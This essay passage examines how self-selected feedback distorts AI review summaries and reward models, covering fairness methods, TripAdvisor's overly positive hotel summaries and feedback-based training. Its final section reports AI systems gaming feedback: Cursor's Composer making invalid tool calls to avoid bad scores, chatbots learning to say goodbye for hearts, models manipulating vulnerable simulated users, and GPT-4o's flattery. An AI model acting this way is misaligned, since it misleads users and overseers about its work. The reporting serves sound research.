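A simple fix is to have the model count the opinions before summarizing them. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many of the reviews were positive and how many negative, then write a summary that reflected those frequencies. Each model summarized 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. The two sides were equal in a third of the sets, and one side made up 75% in each of the others.

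The standard here was proportional representation. One of the measures shows how far the mix of opinions in a summary departs from the mix in the input, so lower is better. These are the scores when the prompt also told the model to think step by step:

| | Without counting | With counting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, reviews | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 25.5 | 30.0 |

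The improvements in the first two rows are modest, and the instruction made the smallest model's results worse. In one example, that model skipped the counting and went straight to the summary. Just telling a model to be fair did very little. It changed GPT-4o mini's score on reviews from 30.8 to 30.7 and made GPT-4o's slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues got the fairest summaries by putting the correct counts in the prompt. An aggregator with star ratings or votes can do this easily, because ordinary software can count them without error. With free text, the counts have to come from a step like Consult's, and they will include its mistakes. Even correct counts describe only the respondents, so a model that matched them perfectly would write a 37% positive summary of the imaginary hotel.

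### Combining the opinions before writing

An aggregator can also decide what the summary should convey before a language model writes it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40% of the films, critics clearly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot. One language model turned each review into a list of verdicts on seven aspects. A formula then combined the lists, and a second model put the result into words.

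The formula comes from belief merging, a branch of logic that deals with combining contradictory sources. It calculates the total distance from each possible set of verdicts on the film to all the critics' lists, then selects the set with the smallest total. If several sets tie, it averages them.

The researchers compared this with a method called Fusion-of-N, in which the model merges the reviews while it writes. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 1.45 to 6.89 on coverage of the critics' opinions. GPT-5's coverage score fell slightly, from 7.03 to 6.88, and its score for showing the disagreements between critics fell from 6.66 to 5.13.

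The formula may contribute to that fall. Suppose 60 critics like a film's plot and 40 don't. Calling the plot good contradicts 40 critics, while calling it bad contradicts 60. If the formula adds up the contradictions and picks the smaller total, it chooses "good", and the summary leaves out the other 40 critics' view unless the aggregator also passes on the split. Combining opinions before writing has the advantage of making the rule visible, unlike leaving the job to the model, but the rule can still favor the majority.

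A general-purpose model also assigned the scores, and models of this kind agreed poorly with people in DeliberationBank. The jump from 1.45 to 6.89 is probably too large to be an artifact of the judging, and the researchers saw the same pattern when they read summaries of 50 films. The smaller differences between the stronger models are less certain.

### Training a model to cover every group

Developers can also train the summarizing model itself. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a method called FairPO, which uses equal coverage as its standard. The model first summarizes a set of documents, and software identifies the groups that the summary most overrepresents and most underrepresents. The model then writes two more summaries, each with a tenth of the documents left out. The omitted documents come from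 the overrepresented group for one summary and from the underrepresented group for the other. Of the three summaries, the model is trained to imitate the one with the most equal coverage and avoid the one with the least equal coverage.

If the model's recent summaries have underrepresented negative reviews, training also gives more weight to examples that favor them. This is meant to correct consistent bias, which can be hidden when each summary is scored separately. A system that always favors the positive side and one that favors each side half the time both write unfair summaries, but only the first misleads readers in the same direction about every product.

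The researchers trained three models and measured both kinds of unfairness on product reviews and tweets, with lower scores being better:

| | Unequal coverage within a summary, before and after | Consistent tilt across summaries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14, 4.53 | 1.30, 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12, 4.04 | 1.57, 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11, 4.15 | 1.35, 0.46 |

Training removed 62% to 73% of the consistent tilt but only 12% to 21% of the unevenness within summaries. A website that publishes thousands of summaries would therefore favor one side less consistently, but a shopper reading a single summary would see only a slight improvement.

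People also compared 30 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary came from a model trained with FairPO and the other from a model trained with ordinary preference tuning, which also teaches a model from good and bad examples. They judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other one fairer in 9.

When the researchers instead prompted the models to match the distribution of opinions in the documents, the summaries became somewhat fairer, but those from two of the three models got much worse in other ways. When a judge model compared the factual accuracy of Gemma 2's new and original summaries, the new ones lost 51 percentage points more often than they won. FairPO did not make the summaries worse in these ways. The models tested were small, and larger ones may follow the prompt without losing accuracy, but an aggregator that adds such an instruction should check that the summaries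 are still correct.

FairPO needs labels for the groups it is supposed to treat equally, such as positive and negative reviews. It can't help people whose opinions differ in a way that nobody labeled. If all the negative reviews are about noise except for one about a missing wheelchair ramp, a summary can cover positive and negative reviews equally without mentioning the ramp.

### Organized campaigns

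Suppose 10,000 people respond to a consultation about a new road. A campaign group has persuaded 8,000 of them to send the same letter opposing it. The other 2,000 write their own responses, 1,200 in favor and 800 against. A tool that classified every response correctly would report 88% opposition. If it counted the identical letters as one response, it would report 40%, or 801 out of 2,001.

Neither figure is an estimate of what the public thinks. The 8,000 people may sincerely oppose the road, so counting them as one person would discard real opinions. But they responded because someone asked them to, like many of the voters who chose the Bible as the Dutch book of the year. An aggregator can avoid choosing between the two figures by reporting the letter and how many people sent it separately from the other responses.

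About 80% of a proportional summary would cover the letter, although one sentence could state its argument. With equal coverage, that sentence could represent all 8,000 people and leave room for the points that others made, but readers would still need the count to know how many people it represents.

A letter-writing campaign can also make a tool look more accurate than it is on individually written responses. Makinson and colleagues average the F1 score over responses, so if 8,000 of 10,000 responses were copies of one letter, that letter would count 8,000 times. A tool that classified the letter perfectly but scored only 0.5 on the other responses would average 0.9. Staff who read 150 random responses to look for missing themes would see about 120 copies of the letter and 30 other responses. Setting the copies aside before testing or sampling would solve both problems, as long as the software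 also recognizes slightly reworded copies.

Even when no campaign has organized responses, comparing a tool with human coders shows only whether it classifies responses as a person would. The coders see the same responses and also lack information about people who didn't respond. The Department for Transport acknowledges that respondents generally select themselves, so the share of responses that mention a theme doesn't measure the share of the public that holds the view.

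The department reports confidence intervals for these shares, calculated by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. Like the hotel chain's margin of error, these intervals account only for chance variation. The interval for opposition to the road would run from about 87% to 89% even if most of the public wanted the road.

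## What a summary may say about people who did not answer

The imaginary hotel's 38 reviews can support three kinds of claim: what reviewers experienced, what guests in general experienced, and what a future guest should watch out for. Suppose that three of the 24 dissatisfied reviewers got food poisoning from the buffet. An aggregator could then write any of these sentences:

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
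|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | "Of the 38 guests who posted reviews, 14 were satisfied and 24 were dissatisfied." | An accurate count of genuine reviews |
| Guests in general | "Between 37% and 78% of guests were satisfied, if dissatisfied guests were one to six times as likely to post a review." | Information from outside the reviews about who posts them |
| What to watch for | "Three guests reported food poisoning after eating at the buffet. Others may have fallen ill without posting a review." | At least one credible, recent report of something serious |

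A statement about reviewers alone requires no assumptions about guests who left no review, but it can still be wrong. To make it accurate, the aggregator has to leave out fake reviews, read the genuine ones correctly and state what period they cover.

A claim about guests in general needs far more evidence than the reviews provide. The range in the table is only as reliable as the assumed ratio, which the reviews can't confirm. A phone survey of randomly chosen guests who left no review would let the hotel drop that assumption.

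A summary can warn of a problem without establishing how common it is. If the three reviewers are right about what made them ill, at least three of the 1,000 guests got food poisoning, whatever led them to write about it. But it would be a mistake to conclude from 3 of the 38 reviews that 8% of guests fell ill, because people who have had food poisoning have an unusually strong reason to post a review.

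A careless summary can state reviewers' opinions as fact about the hotel, as in "The breakfast is excellent," which goes even further than attributing those opinions to all guests.

### A "spotless" hotel with 102 mentions of food poisoning

TripAdvisor's AI summary of the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star hotel in Cape Verde, described "spacious rooms", restaurants with "rave reviews" and "spotless" cleanliness. The British consumer organization Which? (2026) read the reviews for an investigation published in July and found 102 mentions of food poisoning. Of the 32 one- and two-star reviews posted between December 2025 and April 2026, 14 reported that someone in the reviewer's group had fallen seriously ill. At least 412 holidaymakers who say they became ill after staying at the hotel have joined a legal action.

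A summary's wording can also play down a problem the system detected. Several reviewers of a hotel in Turkey described repeated sexual harassment by male staff. TripAdvisor's summary described the service as "friendly" and added only that a few guests had noted lapses.

Which? points out that 102 mentions don't necessarily mean 102 sick guests. It doesn't give the hotel's total number of reviews, so the mentions may be a small share. Some may also predate the 12 months the summary covers. But even a few recent reports of flies and birds in the buffet food are hard to reconcile with "spotless".

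Google's AI overview of the same hotel included a warning about "potential for illness", and it mentioned outbreaks when Which? added the location to its search. So a short AI summary can include such a warning. But Google's overview may have drawn on other sources, such as news about the legal action, so this wasn't a test of two systems on the same reviews.

TripAdvisor told Which? that every month, language models identify the most common themes in the past year's reviews and turn them into a short text. It said the system treats reviews equally whatever their rating, and acknowledged that serious but rare issues, such as a small number of reports about illness, "may not be identified as a dominant theme".

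TripAdvisor formally replied that it fundamentally disagreed with the investigation's premise. It argued that the summaries are snapshots of large numbers of reviews and don't replace them, and that readers can click through to the quotes behind each point or to all the reviews. It also said its AI tools haven't hidden or suppressed any review. TripAdvisor said it continuously refines its systems, which capture all types of feedback and automatically remove the AI summary when travelers warn of serious incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. It was also looking into cases in which its chatbot had used reviews of the wrong property. The company called the suggestion that its tools endanger travelers unfounded and designed to generate controversy, and said its users have the common sense to check AI advice against the site's more than a billion reviews and contributions.

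RIU, which runs the hotel, replied that health and safety is its main priority and that outside consultancies certify its hygiene standards. It said its six hotels in Cape Verde had more than 400,000 guests in 2025.

TripAdvisor is right that the reviews were still there to read. But its safeguard evidently did not remove the Riu Palace's summary, and TripAdvisor doesn't include food poisoning or harassment in its examples of incidents that trigger it. Its chatbot also told Which? that food poisoning at the hotel was "quite unlikely". That could be true, given how many guests the hotel has. If 1% of them fell ill, food poisoning would be unlikely for any one guest, but many people would still want to know about it.

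Which? chose its examples, so they don't show how often TripAdvisor's summaries are too positive. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the summaries of 905 US hotels with 96,630 of their reviews. On VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars, and it was also wider for hotels with few reviews.

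This measure probably exaggerates the slant. VADER adds up the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total, x, into x / √(x² + 15). A total of 4 gives 0.72 and a total of 10 gives 0.93, so a paragraph full of praise scores higher than a brief review that is just as favorable. Comparing one text with an average of many also inflates the gap. If 85% of reviews score 0.95 and 15% score −0.65, their average is 0.71, but a single paragraph with the same mix of praise and complaints could easily score above 0.9. This effect would be strongest for hotels with mixed reviews, where Quan and Shen found the widest gaps.

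### Why counting themes fails for rare, serious harm

Counting themes is a reasonable way to describe an ordinary stay. If most reviewers mention the location, it probably matters to many other guests too, and readers lose little if the summary leaves out a squeaky door that annoyed one person. But for someone deciding where to stay, the importance of a theme depends on more than how common it is:

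importance ≈ probability × size of the benefit or harm

Suppose 60% of a hotel's guests enjoy the view, which is worth $10 to each of them, and 1% get food poisoning, which costs each of them $3,000. On average, the view adds $6 to the value of a stay and the risk of food poisoning takes away $30. A summary that ranked themes by frequency would put the view first and probably leave out the food poisoning. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, because even 100 reports of food poisoning are only 2% of 5,000 reviews, too few for a main theme.

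Self-selection also affects reports of harm differently from the absence of such reports. One true report proves that the harm happened, but a lack of reports proves very little. If ten of the imaginary hotel's guests got food poisoning and each had the average 3.8% chance of posting a review, the chance that none of them posted one is

(1 − 0.038)^10 ≈ 0.68

So about two-thirds of such hotels would have no reports of food poisoning. Calling a hotel "spotless" or "safe" is a claim about nearly every guest's stay, which reports from a few dozen volunteers can't support.

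An aggregator can't warn readers about every report of food poisoning, however. Some reports are false, some guests blame the hotel for an illness they caught on the plane, and any large hotel will eventually get a few. If every summary carried a warning, readers would learn to ignore them. Comparing similar hotels helps, because guests with food poisoning are probably about as likely to post a review wherever they stay, so much of the bias should cancel. If similar hotels average one report per 1,000 reviews and this one has 20, self-selection is unlikely to explain the difference, unless a news story or a lawsuit has prompted its sick guests to post.

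Other companies have adopted different rules, according to PhocusWire, a travel industry news site. GetYourGuide, which sells tours, always includes the most common criticism. That prevents a summary from being all praise, but the most common criticism of a kayaking tour may be its length, even if a few reviewers reported nearly drowning. Google Maps publishes no summary if it can't find a consistent theme, but that rule wouldn't add a warning to the summaries it does publish. Booking.com summarizes properties with at least 15 text reviews from the past three years. If 2% of reviews report a hazard, the chance that 15 randomly chosen reviews all omit it is 74%.

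Unlike these rules, TripAdvisor's rule about deaths, drugging and sexual assault gives a theme more weight because it is serious. It does this by removing the summary instead of adding a warning. Readers then have more reason to look at the reviews, but they don't learn why the summary is missing.

### Whether readers correct for what is missing

TripAdvisor's defense depends on readers checking the reviews. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the booking site Trip.com in which AI summaries increased purchases and led people to browse more hotels instead of reading detailed reviews. This suggests that many readers will check less when they have a summary. Comparing more hotels may help them find a better one, but reading fewer reviews makes them more dependent on the summaries.

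Readers may also not notice what a summary leaves out. *DiSCo* (2026) argues that people assume AI summaries are complete and can't tell whether reviewers omitted a topic because it was unremarkable or because it was a problem. If a summary of a seaside hotel never mentions the beach, for example, the beach may be hard to reach. The paper proposes an interface that shows which expected topics are missing, but readers still wouldn't know whether guests who didn't mention the beach had no complaints about it or just didn't write.

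Some evidence suggests that people often fail to allow for self-selection. In Li and Hitt's study, some Amazon shoppers apparently trusted inflated early ratings. People also seem to differ sharply in how they handle selection. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which each human participant and five computer players received six private signals between them. The participant had to guess a quantity that depended on the average of all six, but saw only a selected subset. Most participants either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully, and Enke found no sizable group in between.

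Readers of a hotel's reviews have a harder task because they don't know how the selection works. Even a reader who realizes that angry guests write more often might adjust the 37% too little or too much.

*Mislearning from Censored Data* argues that clear reminders of selection should make people less likely to ignore it. Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, tested a design with a similar purpose on an experimental hotel-booking website. The design showed what kinds of people had written the reviews, how extreme their emotions were and which aspects of the hotel they had mentioned. Participants who saw this information were more aware of self-selection and more satisfied with their decisions, though that doesn't mean they made better ones. The display can show that most reviewers felt strongly, but not how guests who didn't write reviews felt.

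Guests who trust an overly positive summary may be disappointed when they arrive. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of this by Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and colleagues, published in *Tourism Management* in August 2026. They studied Ctrip, a Chinese booking site that began adding AI summaries in late 2023, at different times in different cities. Using reviews from five cities, they compared hotels that already had summaries with hotels that did not have them yet. After the summaries appeared, average ratings fell and became more varied.

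The researchers also ran a randomized experiment, in which people who saw positively slanted summaries expected more from their trip. The summaries had little effect on expectations about objective features, such as distances, which people can check for themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that inflated expectations left guests less satisfied with their choice. But the experiment, as Nordqvist describes it, measured expectations before a trip, so it shows that slanted summaries can raise expectations, but not that disappointment caused the lower ratings on Ctrip.

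Self-selection could also explain those lower ratings. Nordqvist mentions another study, which estimated that new reviews of hotels in Singapore fell by 27.5% after TripAdvisor introduced AI summaries, with a larger decline among highly rated reviews. Suppose a site used to receive 800 five-star reviews and 200 two-star reviews a month, and now receives 560 and 165, which is also a 27.5% decline. The average falls from 4.40 to 4.32 stars and the ratings become slightly more varied, even though no guest is less satisfied than before.

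The evidence on ratings is also inconsistent. The remaining reviewers in Singapore wrote longer reviews and gave slightly lower ratings, whereas Cheng and colleagues, who compared TripAdvisor with Expedia, found shorter reviews and higher ratings. Both studies found fewer reviews, so summaries seem to change who writes, but it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the average rating.

### Describe the respondents, decline to generalize, or estimate

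An aggregator can avoid mistakes about silent people by describing only the respondents. British consumer law largely takes this approach. The UK's consumer protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), publishes guidance called *Reviews* that aims for a full and accurate picture of "reviewers' experiences". The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025) explains that the law also bans misleading "consumer review information", which includes overall summaries and star ratings. It warns, for example, against highlighting positive reviews that don't reflect what reviewers reported overall. By that standard, a summary of the imaginary hotel should be mostly negative, even though most guests were satisfied.

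The guidance addresses one form of self-selection, saying that encouraging only satisfied customers to leave reviews may break the law. It doesn't settle whether leaving out rare reports of illness would also break it, because its examples of misleading review information involve fake reviews and paid rankings. But in a statement on the British launch of Meta's AI agent Muse, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to AI products as it does to any other, and that businesses must not omit key information when telling consumers about a product.

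Even if a summary describes only respondents, readers will generalize from it. Someone who reads that 24 of 38 reviewers were dissatisfied wants to know whether they would enjoy the hotel, and may take the figure to mean a 63% chance that they wouldn't. The aggregator could therefore state explicitly that the figure doesn't describe guests in general.

Many survey researchers favor such a refusal. Langer argues that samples of volunteers estimate a population's characteristics less accurately than random samples do. Dutwin (2025), who runs NORC's AmeriSpeak, a competing panel recruited by random sampling, concedes that estimates from volunteers are often close to national benchmarks but finds them less stable for smaller groups. The polling company Gallup decides by topic, and advises against using online volunteers to study subjects or groups closely tied to internet access, such as older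 people with low incomes. By the same reasoning, reviews may be a good source for whether the hotel has a pool, but not for the share of guests who were satisfied, since satisfaction affects who writes.

AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, has rules both for giving a measure of precision and for declining to give one. AAPOR (2016) listed four common ways to calculate the precision of results from volunteers, including the ordinary formula for a random sample, and asked researchers to disclose certain information with each. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, from its 2021 code of ethics, allow a measure of precision only if researchers define it and describe in detail how they built the underlying model and checked its assumptions. Under AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), researchers who can't do this must state that they didn't select people at random and that they give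 no measure of precision, and must say how this may affect the conclusions. For the hotel, a suitable statement might be: "These guests chose to post reviews. We give no margin of error, and the share of all guests who were satisfied may be much higher or lower."

AAPOR's rules also apply to analyses of existing texts, in which the population can be the texts themselves. For TripAdvisor's summary, that would be all the hotel's reviews from the past 12 months. An analyst who has read them all has no sampling error to report, as long as the conclusions are about the reviews and not the guests. The 2026 rules require researchers to disclose which tasks AI performed and where people checked its work. AAPOR wrote these rules for survey researchers, but a review site could follow them without making its summaries much longer. AAPOR lets a short report refer readers to a fuller one for the details,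 and a summary could do this with a link.

A refusal still leaves the reader without an answer. Travelers have to choose a hotel, and they usually know less about who writes reviews than the website does. This is the best argument for publishing an estimate with its assumptions. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters report a total margin of error, which covers both chance and bias:

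total margin of error = √(largest possible value of variance + bias²)

Suppose the hotel publishes 37% but accepts that the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 78%. With 38 answers, chance typically causes an error of about 8 points, and bias could cause one of up to 41, so the total margin is √(8² + 41²), or about 42 points. If the hotel instead publishes the middle of the range, 57%, the largest possible bias falls to about 21 points and the total margin to about 22. A margin of 22 points around 57% is much less likely to mislead readers than the usual 15 points around 37%.

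The estimate still depends on assumptions that the aggregator chooses. From the same 38 reviews, the hotel could assume a ratio of 6 and report that 78% of guests were satisfied, while a competitor could assume no bias and report 37%. Bailey and Brick mention a similar concern about weighting, that people could manipulate the method to change the result. Publishing the whole range or choosing the assumptions before reading the reviews makes this harder. But a range of 37% to 78% won't help anyone choose between two hotels, so if an aggregator has no evidence to narrow it, declining to give an estimate may be just as useful.

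### What governments say about consultation responses

Governments usually describe the respondents to a consultation and add caveats, such as the Department for Transport's warning about self-selection. Other caveats concern how accurately analysts read the responses. The Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* reports on 15,628 responses about a local property tax. Researchers read a sample of 250 answers to each open question to list the themes, then had three language models match the remaining answers to those themes.

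The researchers reviewed 50 examples of each theme and reran the analysis if accuracy was below 70%. They warn that this method is less rigorous than reading every response, and that the models may handle ambiguous answers poorly.

The researchers chose the sample of 250 to match the tax bands and districts of the respondents, not those of the Scottish public. They also favored longer answers, and three-quarters of those they sampled were longer than the median. This probably helped them find more themes, but it gave people who wrote at length more influence over the list.

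In many consultations, the share of respondents who hold a view matters less than whether someone has noticed a problem. If one wheelchair user writes that a planned junction would be dangerous to cross, the planners can check it, even if none of the other 9,999 respondents mention it.

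## Training AI models on feedback that users choose to give

A written summary can include a note that it describes only the people who responded, but a reward model outputs only a score. Training pushes the language model toward answers that score highly, whoever supplied the ratings. Self-selection does harm mainly when it affects some answers more than others.

### When the ranking of answers survives

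Suppose 1,000 users see answer A, and 800 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 6% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, A gets 16 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, so its observed approval is 57%. Another 1,000 users see answer B, which satisfies only 700 of them. If 6% of both the satisfied and the dissatisfied users click, B gets 42 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down. Its observed approval is 70%, higher than A's even though B satisfied fewer users.

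The reason is easier to see with odds, the number of satisfied users for every dissatisfied one. Let q be the share of users an answer satisfies, and let r₊ and r₋ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user click. Then

observed odds = (q × r₊) / ((1 − q) × r₋) = [q / (1 − q)] × [r₊ / r₋]

The observed odds of approval are the true odds multiplied by the response ratio, which is the response rate of satisfied users divided by that of dissatisfied ones.

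| | Users satisfied | True odds | Response ratio | Observed odds | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80% | 4.00 | 2% / 6% = 0.33 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Answer B | 70% | 2.33 | 6% / 6% = 1 | 2.33 | 70% |

If the response ratio were 0.33 for both answers, B's observed approval would be 44%. Both answers' observed approval would be far too low, but A would still correctly rank ahead of B. The ranking flips when B's advantage in response ratio is larger than A's advantage in true odds. Here A's true odds are 1.7 times B's, but B's response ratio is three times A's.

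The ranking of two answers is much easier to reverse when they are similar in quality. If A satisfied 72% of users instead of 80%, B would rank above A with a response ratio only 11% higher than A's. This matters because training often compares several answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt.

A reward model that learns to predict whether a click will be a thumbs-up gives each answer a score of

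log(q / (1 − q)) + log(r₊ / r₋)

If the response ratio is the same for every answer, the last term adds the same amount to every score and cancels out when training compares two answers. If the ratio varies, the term becomes part of what training rewards. Ranking answers requires less information than estimating average quality, which Morandi and Viswanathan attempted, because the developer needs to know only that the response ratio is the same for every answer, not its value.

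### Answers that make people click

An answer's score rises if it satisfies more users or if more of its satisfied users click. Suppose a cheerful closing line doubles the share of A's satisfied users who click thumbs-up, from 2% to 4%, without making anyone more satisfied. A's observed approval rises from 57% to 73%. At the old response rates, A would have had to satisfy 89% of its users to reach that figure. Halving the rate at which dissatisfied users click has the same effect, so an answer also scores higher if its mistakes are hard to notice.

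Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Meta AI chatbot whose users could press and hold a message to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, counting messages without one as negative.

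A model trained this way learns q × r₊, the chance that a user is satisfied and also reacts. A constant response ratio then does not guarantee a correct ranking, because r₊ itself has to be the same for every answer. By this measure, A would score 1.6% and B 4.2%.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

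| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.7% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, both versions that used hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. One reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

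Users may also have enjoyed the new versions more, since their tone was warmer and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But greater satisfaction may not explain the whole 28% rise in hearts. If 80% of messages had already satisfied their readers, that share could have grown by at most a quarter, to 100%.

The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to counteract these low scores.

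A model can learn to keep its failures out of the data. Cursor, a coding tool, trains its model Composer on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, that they originally discarded cases in which Composer made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad score. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

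Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. *CharacterFlywheel* reported that models learned to avoid clarifying questions because users didn't give those questions a thumbs-up. In both cases, training favored the behavior that scored better in the recorded feedback, whether or not a question would have helped the user.

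The people who respond most can also have an outsized influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Self-selection could make this problem worse, though the experiment didn't depend on it. If the vulnerable 2% were ten times as likely as other users to give feedback, they would supply 17% of it.

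Some evidence suggests that real users can give harmful answers good ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution or telling someone to leave their partner. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with this potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Users may have liked these conversations more, or those who liked them may have been more likely to rate them, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

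### Learning from what people copy

Developers can avoid asking for ratings by recording what users do anyway, such as copying an answer or sharing it. This gives them far more data, but only positive data, since nobody "uncopies" a bad answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method for such data, called ImplicitRM. It starts from four groups of cases:

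| | User would copy this kind of answer if they liked it | User wouldn't copy this kind of answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| User doesn't like the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

A simple reward model would treat every uncopied answer as disliked, which is wrong for the group in the top right. ImplicitRM instead estimates how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each group. One small neural network estimates p, the chance that the user liked the answer. Another estimates t, the chance that the user is willing to copy an answer of that kind. If the user didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

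p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose a user copies neither a factual answer nor a chatty reply, and p, the chance that the user likes a response, starts at 0.7 for both. People often copy factual answers they like, so t, the chance that a user copies a response they like, might be 0.8 for the factual answer. The absence of a copy then lowers the chance that the user liked it to 32%. People rarely copy small talk, so t might be 0.05 for the chatty reply, and the chance falls only to 69%. Training treats the two responses as 32% and 69% liked, and the method recalculates these chances after each update with the new estimates of p and t.

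The researchers tested ImplicitRM against 15 other methods, including the simple one, on three public datasets that already contained ratings. They hid many of the positive ratings and all of the negative ones, then checked how well each reward model recovered the original ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains:

| Dataset and rating | Uncopied answers count as disliked | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
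|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM slightly outperformed the best alternative overall, though other methods had a lower average absolute error on the first two datasets. It outperformed the simple method by much more, especially when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked and 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

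The better scores also improved the language models trained on them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of several reward models, then used another AI model to judge the replies to harmful requests. On one benchmark, 77% of replies were judged safe after training with the simple reward model, 84% with the best alternative and 88% with ImplicitRM.

It is less clear how well ImplicitRM would work with real users. How often they copy answers reveals only p × t. If users copy an answer 20% of the time, everyone may like it and one in five may copy it, or only one in five may like it and all of those may copy it. Swapping the estimates of p and t would fit the data equally well. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of the four groups' probabilities are already correct.

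Something other than the copies must therefore help to separate liking from copying. In the main tests, it may have been the language model beneath the two networks, which was itself a reward model. However, ImplicitRM also beat the simple method when built on five other language models.

The simulation may also have been too easy. The researchers say they hid a random share of the liked answers, which would give every liked answer the same chance of being copied. If so, the tests left out the difference between factual answers and small talk that ImplicitRM is meant to handle.

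Many of the same researchers developed a companion method for votes and other ratings that users volunteer. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) weights each rating by the inverse of the chance that a user would rate that answer. But if that chance depends only on the answer, and not on whether the user liked it, all 28 clicks on answer A get the same weight, and its approval stays at 57%. Correcting the flip would require separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users.

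### What caused GPT-4o's flattery

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known failure of training on user feedback, although it is uncertain how much self-selection contributed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions on April 27 so that it would flatter users less, and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account in May, it described several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

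OpenAI still considers the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it suspects the clicks amplified the flattery. It doesn't discuss whether the users who clicked differed from those who didn't.

OpenAI's tests before the release suggest that flattery also appealed to people who never rated an answer. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the version that OpenAI later released and were more likely to come back every day. A company can record return visits for everyone in a test, including people who don't give ratings, but these visits may reflect habit as much as satisfaction.

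Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and it released the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update after its release. Those users had selected themselves too, so OpenAI couldn't tell from their complaints what share of users disliked the flattery. But the problem they complained about was real, and OpenAI could confirm it by looking at the model's answers.

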